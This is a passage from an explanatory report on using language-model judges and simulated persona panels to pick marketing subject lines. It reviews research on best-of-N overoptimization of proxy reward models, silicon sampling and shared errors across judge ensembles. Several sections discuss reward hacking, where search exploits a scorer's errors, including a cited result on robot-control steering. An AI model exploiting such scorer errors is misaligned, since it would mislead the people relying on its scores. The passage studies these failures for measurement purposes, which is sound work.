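√(min{log M, K}).

More search helps until K reaches about log M. After that, only more data helps.

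They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random share p of them relevant. Someone collects M comparisons without knowing which prompt will come up, and a selection rule then uses the results to choose among the relevant responses. Whatever the rule, its average gain is at most

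σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has one argument for K and another for M.

**The limit from search.** A rule that ignores quality gets an average response. If an informed rule differs from it by K nats, a standard inequality in information theory caps the informed rule's gain at K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The cap is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The normal model gives this same straight line for a perfect scorer.

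The amount of comparison data limits the gain from selection. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so its expected value is still the average. At best, the rule selects the top response among those 2pM, and the maximum of that many normal draws averages at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

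Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this ceiling. Their method compares every pair among √(2M) responses, which takes about M comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, it can cover 775 responses. If the labels are accurate, the comparisons give a complete ranking, and the method selects the highest-ranked relevant response, or the best of a random subset if K is small. If the labels are noisy, it ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won. Each response is in hundreds of comparisons, so the noise mostly averages out.

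The method reaches the ceiling in the limit when search is the bottleneck, but a gap remains when data are the bottleneck. The ceiling grows as √(log M) and the method's gain as √(log √M). Because log √M is half of log M, the two differ by a factor of √2.

### The fits

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 chatbot prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 from all 1,000. The proxies then chose among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, a search of up to 8 nats. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest gold gain across all values of N, then fitted several curves to these peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation between peaks that each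 curve accounts for.

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, accurate labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With accurate labels, √(log M) also fitted well for the larger proxies, with an R² of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion. In the noisy condition, winners were drawn at random, with higher gold scores giving a response a better chance, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the accurate ones. The same form still fitted, but less closely. That result matters for real data because chance decides many A/B tests.

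The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. √(log M) and log M are hard to distinguish because they look almost alike over this range. For the smallest proxy, the difference in fit was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies with accurate labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

The theory also explains the experiments less directly than the good fits suggest. In the model, a comparison gives information only about the two responses in it, but the experiments tested the proxies on new responses to new prompts. All of their gains therefore came from generalization, which the theory leaves out except for the stylized share p. The training pairs also did not overlap, so each response took part in only one comparison. In the model, such data could not yield a gain above 0.56σ, the average advantage of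 the better of two draws, however large M was. The √(log M) curve is therefore best treated as an empirical regularity that a simple model happens to suggest.

The theory doesn't explain a falling gain either. It assumes a scorer that rates each response at the average value the data justify, which is the shrinkage Smith and Winkler recommend. With such a scorer, extra search can't reduce the gain.

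### What this implies for N

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget, K, grow like log(pM). Converting that budget into a number of candidates, N, is an inference from their theory. Since N is roughly exp(K + 1), the useful N grows in proportion to the amount of human data behind the scorer under their rule, but only with the square root of that amount under the method that reaches the lower bound. The bounds on the gain differ by a factor of √2, which corresponds to a large difference in N. With 100 times as many comparisons, a shop could usefully search between 10 and 100 times as many lines.

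Neither bound gives a number of lines, because nobody knows p for subject lines. The experiments don't give one either, since Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of each peak and not the N at which it occurred, and they located the peaks with the gold model's scores. A shop would have to find its own peak with real customers, or stop early and accept a somewhat smaller gain.

With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling on the gain by only about a quarter. The packages in Upworthy's experiments make some 300,000 pairs, as many as in the largest training set here. By this estimate, a business with a hundredth of Upworthy's data would have a ceiling only about a fifth lower.

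### When people do the rating

In both studies the "human" is another language model, which probably makes the results look too good. A proxy and a gold model may share mistakes, such as scoring confident, well-formatted answers too highly. Selecting for a shared mistake raises both scores, so the gold score keeps rising where people's reactions would not improve. Gao and colleagues list this correlation between models as a reason their results might not transfer. Their experiments also leave out any mismatch between the labels people give and what those people want.

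A prompted judge has no M to put into the formula because, unlike the proxies in both studies, it was not trained on the gold model's labels. Its judgments about customers rely on its general training, and neither study shows how large a search that training can support.

Experiments with human raters have to be much smaller than Aouad and colleagues', whose evaluation alone covered more than a million responses. But people's judgments can follow the same rise and fall. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries at increasing degrees of optimization against a reward model, and their preference for the optimized summaries first rose and then fell. The paper also plots human-judged quality against N for best-of-N selection.

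Other evidence is more limited. OpenAI reports that people preferred answers from WebGPT, an early system that answered questions by browsing the web, significantly more often when the best of just four was picked. In robot control, where the true test is what the robot does, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that larger searches increasingly favour actions whose scores are too high.

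A more recent check with human ratings comes from Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They worked with texts that several people had already rated. They gave each text a weight that increases exponentially with its proxy score, and asked how the weighted average of the human ratings changes as the weighting gets stronger. For small KL divergences they proved that

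gain ≈ A·√KL + B·KL,

which is Gao and colleagues' formula with A = a and B = −b. The shape is therefore not peculiar to experiments in which a model plays the human, at least for gentle selection. The proof also shows where the two constants come from. A is √2 times the correlation between scores and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. For B, let Z be the score in standard deviations from its mean and J the human rating minus its average. Then

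B = E[J·Z²] − ⅔·E[J·Z]·E[Z³],

where E stands for the average over all texts. The first term is negative if texts with extreme scores, high or low, tend to have poor ratings. The second corrects for lopsided scores. Both are zero in the normal model.

A shop could estimate A and B from a few hundred rated texts before running any search. Choi and colleagues did this with 1,600 machine-written summaries, using 30% of them to forecast the gain on the rest. Their scorer was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model prompted to act as a judge. At a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, favouring the summaries it scored highly raised the average human rating by 0.068 points on a five-point scale, and the forecasts were off by 0.012 points on average. Picking the better of two texts, the smallest best-of-N search, has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, so the forecast does not extend to best-of-N selection.

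In the same data, the tenth of summaries that GPT-4o scored highest had human ratings 0.17 points above average in the median case. The summaries with its very highest score were 0.05 points below average. People rated four qualities, including coherence and relevance, and the top-scored summaries were below average on two of them. When Choi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's scores with one human rater's and judged the results by the other raters' scores, the top-scored summaries were 0.57 points above average in the median case and never below average.

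A very large search would pick from those top-scored summaries, so on two of the four qualities GPT-4o's picks would have become worse than random ones. Gains fall because of this drop in quality at the top of the ranking. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one older model with one prompt, and only a small group of summaries got the highest score. Summaries of different articles also competed with each other, whereas a shop's lines compete for the same email.

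Choi and colleagues also calculated best-of-N among summaries of the same article, again with one human rater as the scorer. The average gain was 0.23 points at N = 2, 0.44 at N = 8 and 0.50 at N = 64, with no sign of a fall. The levelling off is partly an artefact, because each article had only a small, fixed set of summaries and sampling 64 times picks the same ones repeatedly.

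## How well simulated respondents match real ones

A shop with no record of past email opens can't train a reward model, so it has to use a prompted judge or a persona panel. Most of the evidence on how closely these match real people comes from studies of silicon sampling, which compare a model's survey answers with those of human respondents. The model may be right about the average answer, how widely answers vary, how groups differ, or how reactions differ between stimuli, such as two subject lines. Only the last of these affects which candidate wins.

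To see why, let T_j be the real average response to line j, and suppose the panel's average score for that line is

S_j = c + k·T_j + e_j.

Here c is an error shared by every line, k scales the real differences between lines, and e_j is an error specific to line j. If three lines have real open rates of 18%, 20% and 22%, a panel that predicts 38%, 40% and 42% is 20 points too high on each but ranks them correctly. A panel that predicts 10%, 20% and 30% exaggerates the differences but also ranks the lines correctly. As long as k is positive, only the e_j can make the wrong line win. This is more likely when k is small, because the real differences then affect the scores less.

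### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023). As Li, Li and Qiu recount in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), Argyle's team wrote a first-person backstory for each real participant in a US election survey, using the person's race, age, ideology and other details. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, then answered as that person, for instance by naming a presidential candidate. Within groups such as one party's supporters, the simulated answers resembled the real ones. In the team's strictest test, the model received 11 of a respondent's answers and predicted a twelfth. Ku, Liu and colleagues point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) that even this test compared overall patterns in the two samples, not each person's predicted answer with the real one.

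Bisbee and colleagues published an influential critique in 2024. According to Li and colleagues, it found that a language model's average opinion scores were similar to the survey's, but its answers varied less. The links between respondents' characteristics and their opinions were also often wrong, and some were reversed. Neither study tested which of several messages people would respond to best.

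### Average answers

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, on subjects from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and had 45 models predict what share of a group would choose each option. They measured the distance D between predicted and real shares, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, and compared it with the distance for a guess that all options are equally popular:

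score = 100 · (1 − D_model / D_guess).

If 70% of people choose the first of two options and a model predicts 60%, D is 0.10 for the model and 0.20 for the 50% guess, so the score is 50. The benchmark averages D_guess over each dataset. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8 overall, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero, meaning they did worse than the guess. Scores rose with the logarithm of model size, so current models may well do better. Letting a model reason for longer did not help.

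In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that answers from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, closely matched those of real respondents. They used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. They measured the gap between real and simulated answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. On the US questions it was 0.06 to 0.09 when a model gave one answer per persona, and only 0.01 to 0.02 when it gave a probability for each option. These surveys are public, so the models may have learned some of the results from their training text, which they could not do for the open rate of a new email subject line.

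For the shop, a general error in these averages is part of c and does no harm to the ranking.

### Narrow and agreeable answers

Researchers use the term "variance collapse" for the narrow spread that Bisbee and colleagues noticed. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) measured it in 37 models, which filled in a 68-item workplace questionnaire in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The standard deviation of each employee's answers across the items averaged 1.19 points for real employees and 0.79 for simulated ones. The models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 percentage points more often.

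Li and colleagues suggest a reason. Suppose a share p of customers likes a line, and a model that has to guess one unknown customer's opinion answers "like" with probability q. It is right with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p),

which increases with q whenever p is above one half. If 60% of customers like the line, a model that always answers "like" is right 60% of the time, while one that reproduces the real 60/40 split is right only 52% of the time. Training that rewards correct guesses would therefore push a model towards the most common answer. This fits a result of Hu and colleagues. They found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, improves predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsens them where people are divided.

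Other statistical methods can also produce a narrow spread, and a narrow spread doesn't prove that a simulator predicts badly. Ku and colleagues gave three language models Taiwanese voters' answers to 28 survey questions and had them predict the same voters' answers to 14 others. On average, the models' predictions had between 67% and 85% of the standard deviation of the real answers. The figure was 72% for a random forest, a standard statistical method, which they trained on other voters' answers. The random forest predicted 58% of individual answers correctly, compared with 52% for the best language model.

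The shop's choice depends on how the narrowing affects each line's average. If every persona's rating moves closer to the line's own average, that average and the ranking stay the same, but the margin of error becomes too small. In a panel like Benomar and colleagues', ratings with half the real spread would give a margin half as wide as it should be.

Using each persona's most likely answer is much worse, because most people don't open most marketing emails. If 24% of customers would open line A and 20% would open line B, the most likely answer for nearly every persona is "wouldn't open" for both lines, so they tie at zero and k in the formula falls to zero. The shop can avoid this by asking for the probability of opening, which also gave Chen and colleagues the closer match.

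A narrow panel may also undervalue subject lines that divide people. Suppose customers open an email when their interest exceeds some threshold, and that their interest in an ordinary line is normally distributed, with 20% opening it. If everyone finds a second line slightly more interesting, by 0.1 standard deviations, 23% open it. If a third line has the same average interest as the ordinary one but 1.5 times the spread, 29% open it, because more people find it very interesting, even though more also find it very dull. Selecting by the panel's average interest alone would favor the second line over the third.

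Another common worry is that simulated customers agree with everything. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked for this with scales that contain both statements and their opposites, since someone who agrees with both is agreeing out of habit. The models agreed more than real employees did, but only by 0.24 standard deviations on average. Individual models ranged from 0.54 standard deviations below the human level to 1.26 above it. The test used a workplace questionnaire, though, and the bias may be larger when models judge marketing copy.

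If a persona adds two points to every line's score, the ranking stays the same unless so many lines reach the top of the scale that the best tie with the merely decent. Agreeableness that depends on the wording is more dangerous because it is part of e_j and can change the ranking. For example, "You deserve a treat" might appeal to a simulated customer but not a real one. Showing two lines side by side forces a choice and cancels any boost they share, which may partly explain why Benomar and colleagues' panel did much better with that format.

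### Groups and individuals

Chen and colleagues found large errors in the simulated differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the median gap between demographic groups was 2.3 times the real one in the US survey and 2.5 times in the international one. The model also put the wrong group at the extreme in 50% of US comparisons and 72% of international ones.

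Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar exaggeration in Europe. They built 14,000 personas, each from one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared two models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. The personas' details explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The simulated answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for someone with the same profile, but only at 0.26 to 0.28 with the individual participant's answer.

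Simulated respondents do not always exaggerate differences between groups. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed a persona's job from non-managerial to managerial, or the reverse, and kept everything else the same, answers shifted by 0.49 standard deviations on average, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. Changing the persona's level of education shifted answers by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, though only 15 of the real respondents had secondary education.

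For a shop that sends one line to all its customers, exaggerated group differences matter less than these figures suggest. Suppose a line gets 24% from younger customers and 16% from older ones, but the panel predicts 36% and 4%. If the two groups are the same size, the real and predicted averages are both 20%. The exaggeration does make it more important for the panel to have the right mix of people. If 60% of the personas were younger, the real rates would average 20.8% and the simulated ones 23.2%. A shop that picks a separate line for each group has a bigger problem, because it relies on the differences that such a panel exaggerates.

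Matching individuals matters even less. If the shop randomly shuffled each line's ratings among the personas, every line would keep its average and the same line would win. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) treats a respondent's answers to 100 questions as a point and measures how far real respondents are from the nearest simulated one, relative to their distance from the nearest other real respondent. A fresh sample of real people scores 1.00. On the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. They did worse than a method that draws each answer separately from the real distribution for that question, which scored 1.16 even though it ignores how a person's answers relate to each other. This result would matter to a shop that wants a slate of lines for different tastes, since it has to know which customers like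 which lines, but it has little bearing on the choice of a single winner.

Simple statistical methods did well in the other studies too. Chen and colleagues used a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. No language model beat it at predicting individual answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined several comparisons, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between items, into a score from 0 to 1. The best of the 37 language models scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, which reproduces each item's distribution and the correlations between items, scored 0.82 when fitted to other employees' answers. The real answers of the 100 people the models imitated scored 0.89.

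These are strong arguments against replacing a survey with a model, but weaker ones against using a simulated audience, because each of these methods needs people's answers to the question it predicts. A lookup table or copula can't score a subject line that no customer has seen. The simulator should be compared with methods that can, such as an editor's guess or a simple model trained on past emails.

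### Differences between messages

The studies closest to the shop's problem predict treatment effects in experiments. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 responded to each experiment's materials in the role of many different Americans. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions, so any error common to both cancelled.

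The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before the model's training data ended, so memorized results can't explain the success. In an earlier working paper on the project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects.

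It makes sense to compare the model with human forecasters, because the shop would otherwise rely on an editor. But, as in Landesberg's data, a correlation across many experiments also reflects how well the model predicts which experiments have large effects in general. A crude rule might partly predict this too, such as one that expects a large effect whenever the survey question closely follows the content of the message.

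Megastudies test many interventions at once, often against the same outcome, so they are a better guide to picking one line out of many. In 15 megastudies with 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions correlated less with the real effects than in their main set of experiments, but about as well as pooled expert forecasts did. GPT-4 also systematically overestimated effect sizes in the main set. If it inflates all effects by a similar factor, k is above 1 and the ranking stays the same, but the shop would have to scale down its forecasts.

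Accuracy can depend heavily on the model. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

*The AI interviewer* cites a less favorable result from Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions are probably common in subject lines, since an emoji that helps a joke may ruin an apology, and a large search tries many such combinations.

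According to Suchecki and Florès, Maier and colleagues (2025) tested a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. The test used product concepts, which brings it closer to commercial use. A language model plays a consumer and describes its reaction to a concept in free text. Software then compares that text with a reference statement for each point on a rating scale and converts the similarities into a distribution of ratings. Because the model never picks a number, it can't choose the midpoint every time.

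The test covered 57 surveys on personal-care concepts, with 9,300 human responses. The simulated ranking of purchase intent reached about 90% of human test–retest reliability, which is how well people's ratings agree when they answer the same survey again. If two rounds of a human survey correlated at 0.80, 90% of that would be 0.72. This is good evidence for selection because the test ranks competing products within one category. However, the ratings record what people said they would buy. Suchecki and Florès also don't report how a simple method would have done on the same concepts, and some concepts may have been so obviously weak that almost any judge would have ranked them last.

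### How far the settings move the result

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 real people with 252 combinations of settings. The settings were the model, its temperature (which controls how random its output is) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the number of questions per prompt. Scores on two psychological scales correlated at 0.26 among the real people, but the correlation among the simulated ones ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 depending on the combination. The most accurate combination gave 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed that to −0.18. Settings that did well by one criterion, such as ranking the participants, often did badly by another.

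The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split them at random into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, close to the simulations' typical error of 0.26. Some settings were still far worse than others. In a second study, Cummins reran Argyle and colleagues' test with 11 known answers under 66 settings, and the match between the real and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

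The order of the answer options also affects simulated answers. When Chen and colleagues reversed it on the US survey, about 10% of the answers from their two Claude models changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they repeated the same prompt.

A shop could try many settings on past A/B tests and keep the best, but that is best-of-N selection again, with the same winner's curse. Suppose it tries 252 settings on 20 past tests, and their predictions are all independent coin flips. The best setting will most likely get 16 of the 20 right. To find out whether the chosen setting works, the shop has to try it on tests it didn't use to choose it.

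### From ordinary items to the top of the ranking

Suppose the shop ends up with a simulator that correlates with real open rates at 0.85, as GPT-4 did with experimental effects. That figure describes all lines together. Among the highest-scoring lines, the scores are close together, while the part of a line's appeal that the simulator misses varies as much as ever. The correlation is therefore lower there, even in the normal model:

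| Lines compared | Overall correlation of 0.50 | Overall correlation of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| All lines | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Top 10% by score | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Top 1% | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.39 |

If the errors are normally distributed, a larger search still improves the result. But the shop can't tell from the overall figure whether this holds among the top-scoring candidates, and validity studies include very few candidates like these. Professionals wrote the survey questions, treatments and product concepts in those studies, and presumably tried to make them clear and sensible.

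Averages over ordinary items also hide weak spots. The language models in Ku and colleagues' study correctly predicted 67% of answers about which party would best improve welfare, but only 23% of answers about whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. The second question had an 11-point scale, which makes exact answers harder to predict, but the random forest still predicted 56% of them correctly. If a simulator overrates the few subject lines that fall in such a weak spot, a large search will rank them at the top.

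## Whether a larger panel of simulated judges helps

Other judges can make up for one judge's weak spots only if they don't share them. If one judge overrates exclamation marks and another underrates them, the errors partly cancel in the average. But if every judge overrates them, averaging more judges' scores won't remove the error.

### What averaging removes

Suppose K judges score each line, each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors correlate at c. The variance of the summed errors contains K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of cσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

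σ²[c + (1 − c)/K].

The term containing K is random error, which averaging removes. The rest is error that the judges share, and all of it remains no matter how large the panel is.

The table uses c = 0.58 from survey data for illustration, and the value for subject lines may well be different. As in earlier examples, a single judge's scores correlate with real open rates at 0.5. Errors are normally distributed and independent of a line's real appeal. Gains are in standard deviations.

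| Judges (K) | Error variance (one judge = 1) | Correlation with open rates | True gain, best of 1,000 | True gain if c were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 1.89 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.95 | 3.19 |

Going from one judge to six adds 0.27 to the gain, and the next 94 judges add only 0.06. If the shop instead had one judge score 6,000 lines, it would need as many scores as six judges scoring the same 1,000 lines, and the gain would be almost the same, at 1.86. The six-judge panel is still safer, because searching 1,000 lines is less likely to turn up a rare fault at the top of the ranking.

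### How many independent judges a panel is worth

If judges' errors have an average correlation of c, a panel of K judges has the same error variance as K/(1 + (K − 1)c) independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/c. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using the majority answer of 100 people as the reference. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. Adding more equally correlated judges could not have raised that above 2.6.

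A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But Kohli identified the best model from the same answers, and someone without past results wouldn't know which model to choose. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

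*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.21, for ten open-weight models that compared pairs of chatbot answers. Those ten were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Varying the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

### Errors that simulated respondents share

The 0.58 in the table comes from *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), a study of simulated survey respondents. Six language models from four families answered 60 questions from international opinion surveys in the role of people from 12 countries. Zerhoudi averaged the six models' estimates of the share of people in each country who would choose each answer, and calculated the differences between countries, called contrasts. The study counted an estimate as invalid if it missed the real figure by more than ten percentage points, after allowing for sampling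 error. For 48% of the contrasts, the data could not show whether the estimate was valid or invalid.

Averaging the six models left 58% of their error variance, and 65% of that remainder was the same in every country. If c is the correlation between two models' errors, then c + (1 − c)/6 = 0.58, which makes c about 0.50. The table is therefore slightly too pessimistic, even for these surveys.

Zerhoudi then tested whether disagreement among the models can identify invalid estimates. The measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen invalid estimate shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The AUC was 0.87 for contrasts between countries and 0.71 for single countries. Disagreement can't reveal an error that all six models make. Contrasts did better partly because subtracting one country's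 estimate from another's removes such an error when it is the same in both.

Despite the high AUC, referring the most disputed fifth of contrasts to human respondents cut the invalidity rate only from 63.7% to 54.8%, counting contrasts with a clear verdict. Judging by the shares Zerhoudi reports, nearly all the referred contrasts with a clear verdict were indeed invalid. But invalid contrasts were so common that they also made up most of the contrasts with a clear verdict in the other four fifths.

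### Which shared errors cancel between candidates

For the shop, judge i's error on line j has three parts:

error = a + p_j + m_ij.

Here a is the same for every judge and every line, p_j is common to all judges but differs between lines, and m_ij is the judge's own error. a cancels when the shop compares two lines, and averaging more judges shrinks m_ij, but neither step changes p_j. If all the judges overrate lines that ask a question, a search through 1,000 lines will favour such lines, and a larger search will favour them more.

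The 65% figure does not show that most shared error cancels for a shop. Zerhoudi's contrasts keep the question fixed and change the population, so an error caused by the question's wording drops out. A shop compares different wordings for the same customers, so the errors that remain are those caused by wording. Zerhoudi also notes that the study did not test what happens when someone optimizes against the simulators.

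Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the judges' scores alone can't reveal p_j. Suppose all the judges give a line a score of 9. If its true appeal is 9, they are right, but if it is 5, they all overrate it by 4. The scores and the disagreement between judges are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence about the line, such as real opens.

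Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much damage a search can do. If the panel's errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner of N lines is on average overrated by at most

a + √(2v·log N),

where v bounds the spread of the panel's average error across lines. For normal errors, v is the variance in the panel formula. At c = 0.58, replacing one judge with an unlimited panel would lower the square-root term by only 24%.

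### Ten personas against one generic reader

A persona panel usually runs on a single language model, so the whole panel shares any mistake the model makes regardless of persona. Margins of error based on the spread across personas, like the ones Benomar and colleagues used, don't account for these shared mistakes. If the errors of 935 personas in comparing two lines correlated at 0.58, the panel's typical error would be about 36 times the standard error calculated from their spread.

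*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested whether personas help at all, using 190 Upworthy experiments with a clear winning headline. In a panel of ten demographic personas, each persona scored every headline three times. A generic reader with no persona scored every headline 30 times, so both averages came from 30 scores. The table shows how often the panel and the generic reader each picked the headline that got the most clicks, with partial credit for ties.

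| Model | Ten personas | Generic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% |

Upworthy's random assignment may have failed during part of 2013 and early 2014. Without the experiments from that period, the generic reader still led by 11 points with Gemini and 22 with GPT-4.1.

Combining the personas' scores differently did not bring the panel up to the level of the generic reader. In a larger set of 399 experiments with a looser test for a winner, Maiorano tried six rules, including the median and two voting methods. The median did best, at 39.3%, compared with 49.2% for the generic reader and 30.4% for picking at random.

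Maiorano suggests that the generic reader may draw on the model's general knowledge of headlines while role-play adds unhelpful detail, but the experiment can't confirm this. Each headline was scored separately, a format in which Benomar and colleagues' panel also did no better than chance. The generic reader did better despite the same handicap. However, its scores can tie, which is a drawback for large searches. On Gemini, it gave all the headlines within an experiment the same average score in 51 of the 188 experiments with complete data.

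The result may not hold for other panels or audiences. For titles of images reposted on Reddit, the panel picked the best title 40.3% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the generic reader. However, those posts were not randomized experiments, and it is unclear how the sample was chosen. Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools that simulate reactions to marketing copy.

### When the subject line changes the simulated reader

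*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing what a simulated person reads can also change who that person is, which can't happen in an A/B test of subject lines with real people. A prompt such as "you are a 30-year-old man" leaves almost everything about the man open, and the model fills in the rest from whatever else it reads. For example, it may play a serious athlete if his health coach uses technical language, or someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. Comparing the two men's satisfaction then mixes the effect of the coach with the difference between the men.

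The simulated people can differ from one stimulus to the next, which is confounding, the problem that random assignment is meant to prevent. Let L be the traits in the prompt, X the whole person and A the stimulus. A real experiment averages reactions over people drawn from P(X | L), which is the same for every stimulus, while the simulation averages over P(X | A, L), which can change with the stimulus.

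Suppose 10% of a shop's customers are runners, and 50% of runners and 15% of everyone else open an email with the subject line "Your next marathon starts here". Its real open rate is 18.5%, below the usual 20%. If reading the line makes 60% of the simulated customers respond as runners, the simulated rate is 36%. In effect, each niche line is judged by an audience that suits it. Adding personas won't help if they all drift in the same direction, because the drift is then part of p_j.

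Lin and colleagues detect drift by asking the simulated person about things the stimulus could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between two stimuli by more than chance, the simulated populations differ. They ran this check on several models, with leading statements before survey questions and with conversations recommending books or films. They found substantial drift in most cases, though two smaller or older models showed very little in the film conversations.

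Their remedy is to ask the simulated person for further traits, add one set of answers to the persona and use that persona for both stimuli. In the survey experiments, generic demographics such as region, income, education and marital status sometimes made the drift worse. Traits closely related to the stimulus and the outcome usually reduced it. The estimated effects changed during the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted them, although some bias may remain. For the marathon line, the persona should therefore include whether the customer runs. Personas built from purchase records may already contain this. Showing both lines to the same simulated customer in one prompt might also help, since both would then have the same reader, but Lin and colleagues did not test that.

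### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers tried combining several reward models, known as an ensemble, before persona panels became common. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They trained five small proxies on the same data with different random seeds, then searched up to 12,500 answers. They compared three ways to combine the scores:

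- the average
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five.

With accurate labels, none of the three rules overoptimized, and the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, the advantage grew to about 75%. The plain average then overoptimized, but the two more cautious rules did not.

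The invented one-in-1,000 fault shows why caution can matter when combining scores. If each of five judges overrates a different one in 1,000 lines by so much that the line still wins after averaging, the average has five times as many faulty lines. The chance that one of them wins a search of 1,000 rises from 63% to over 99%. With the median, three judges would have to overrate the same line, which would happen in about one search in 100,000. If all five judges overrate the same lines, the median, the average and the minimum all fail.

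Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found shared faults of this kind. They trained reward models on human preferences and used them to pick summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model scored the winner above an unselected summary 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining (the initial training on general text), and 90% for an ensemble of five each pretrained with a different random seed. Simply averaging the ensemble's scores worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

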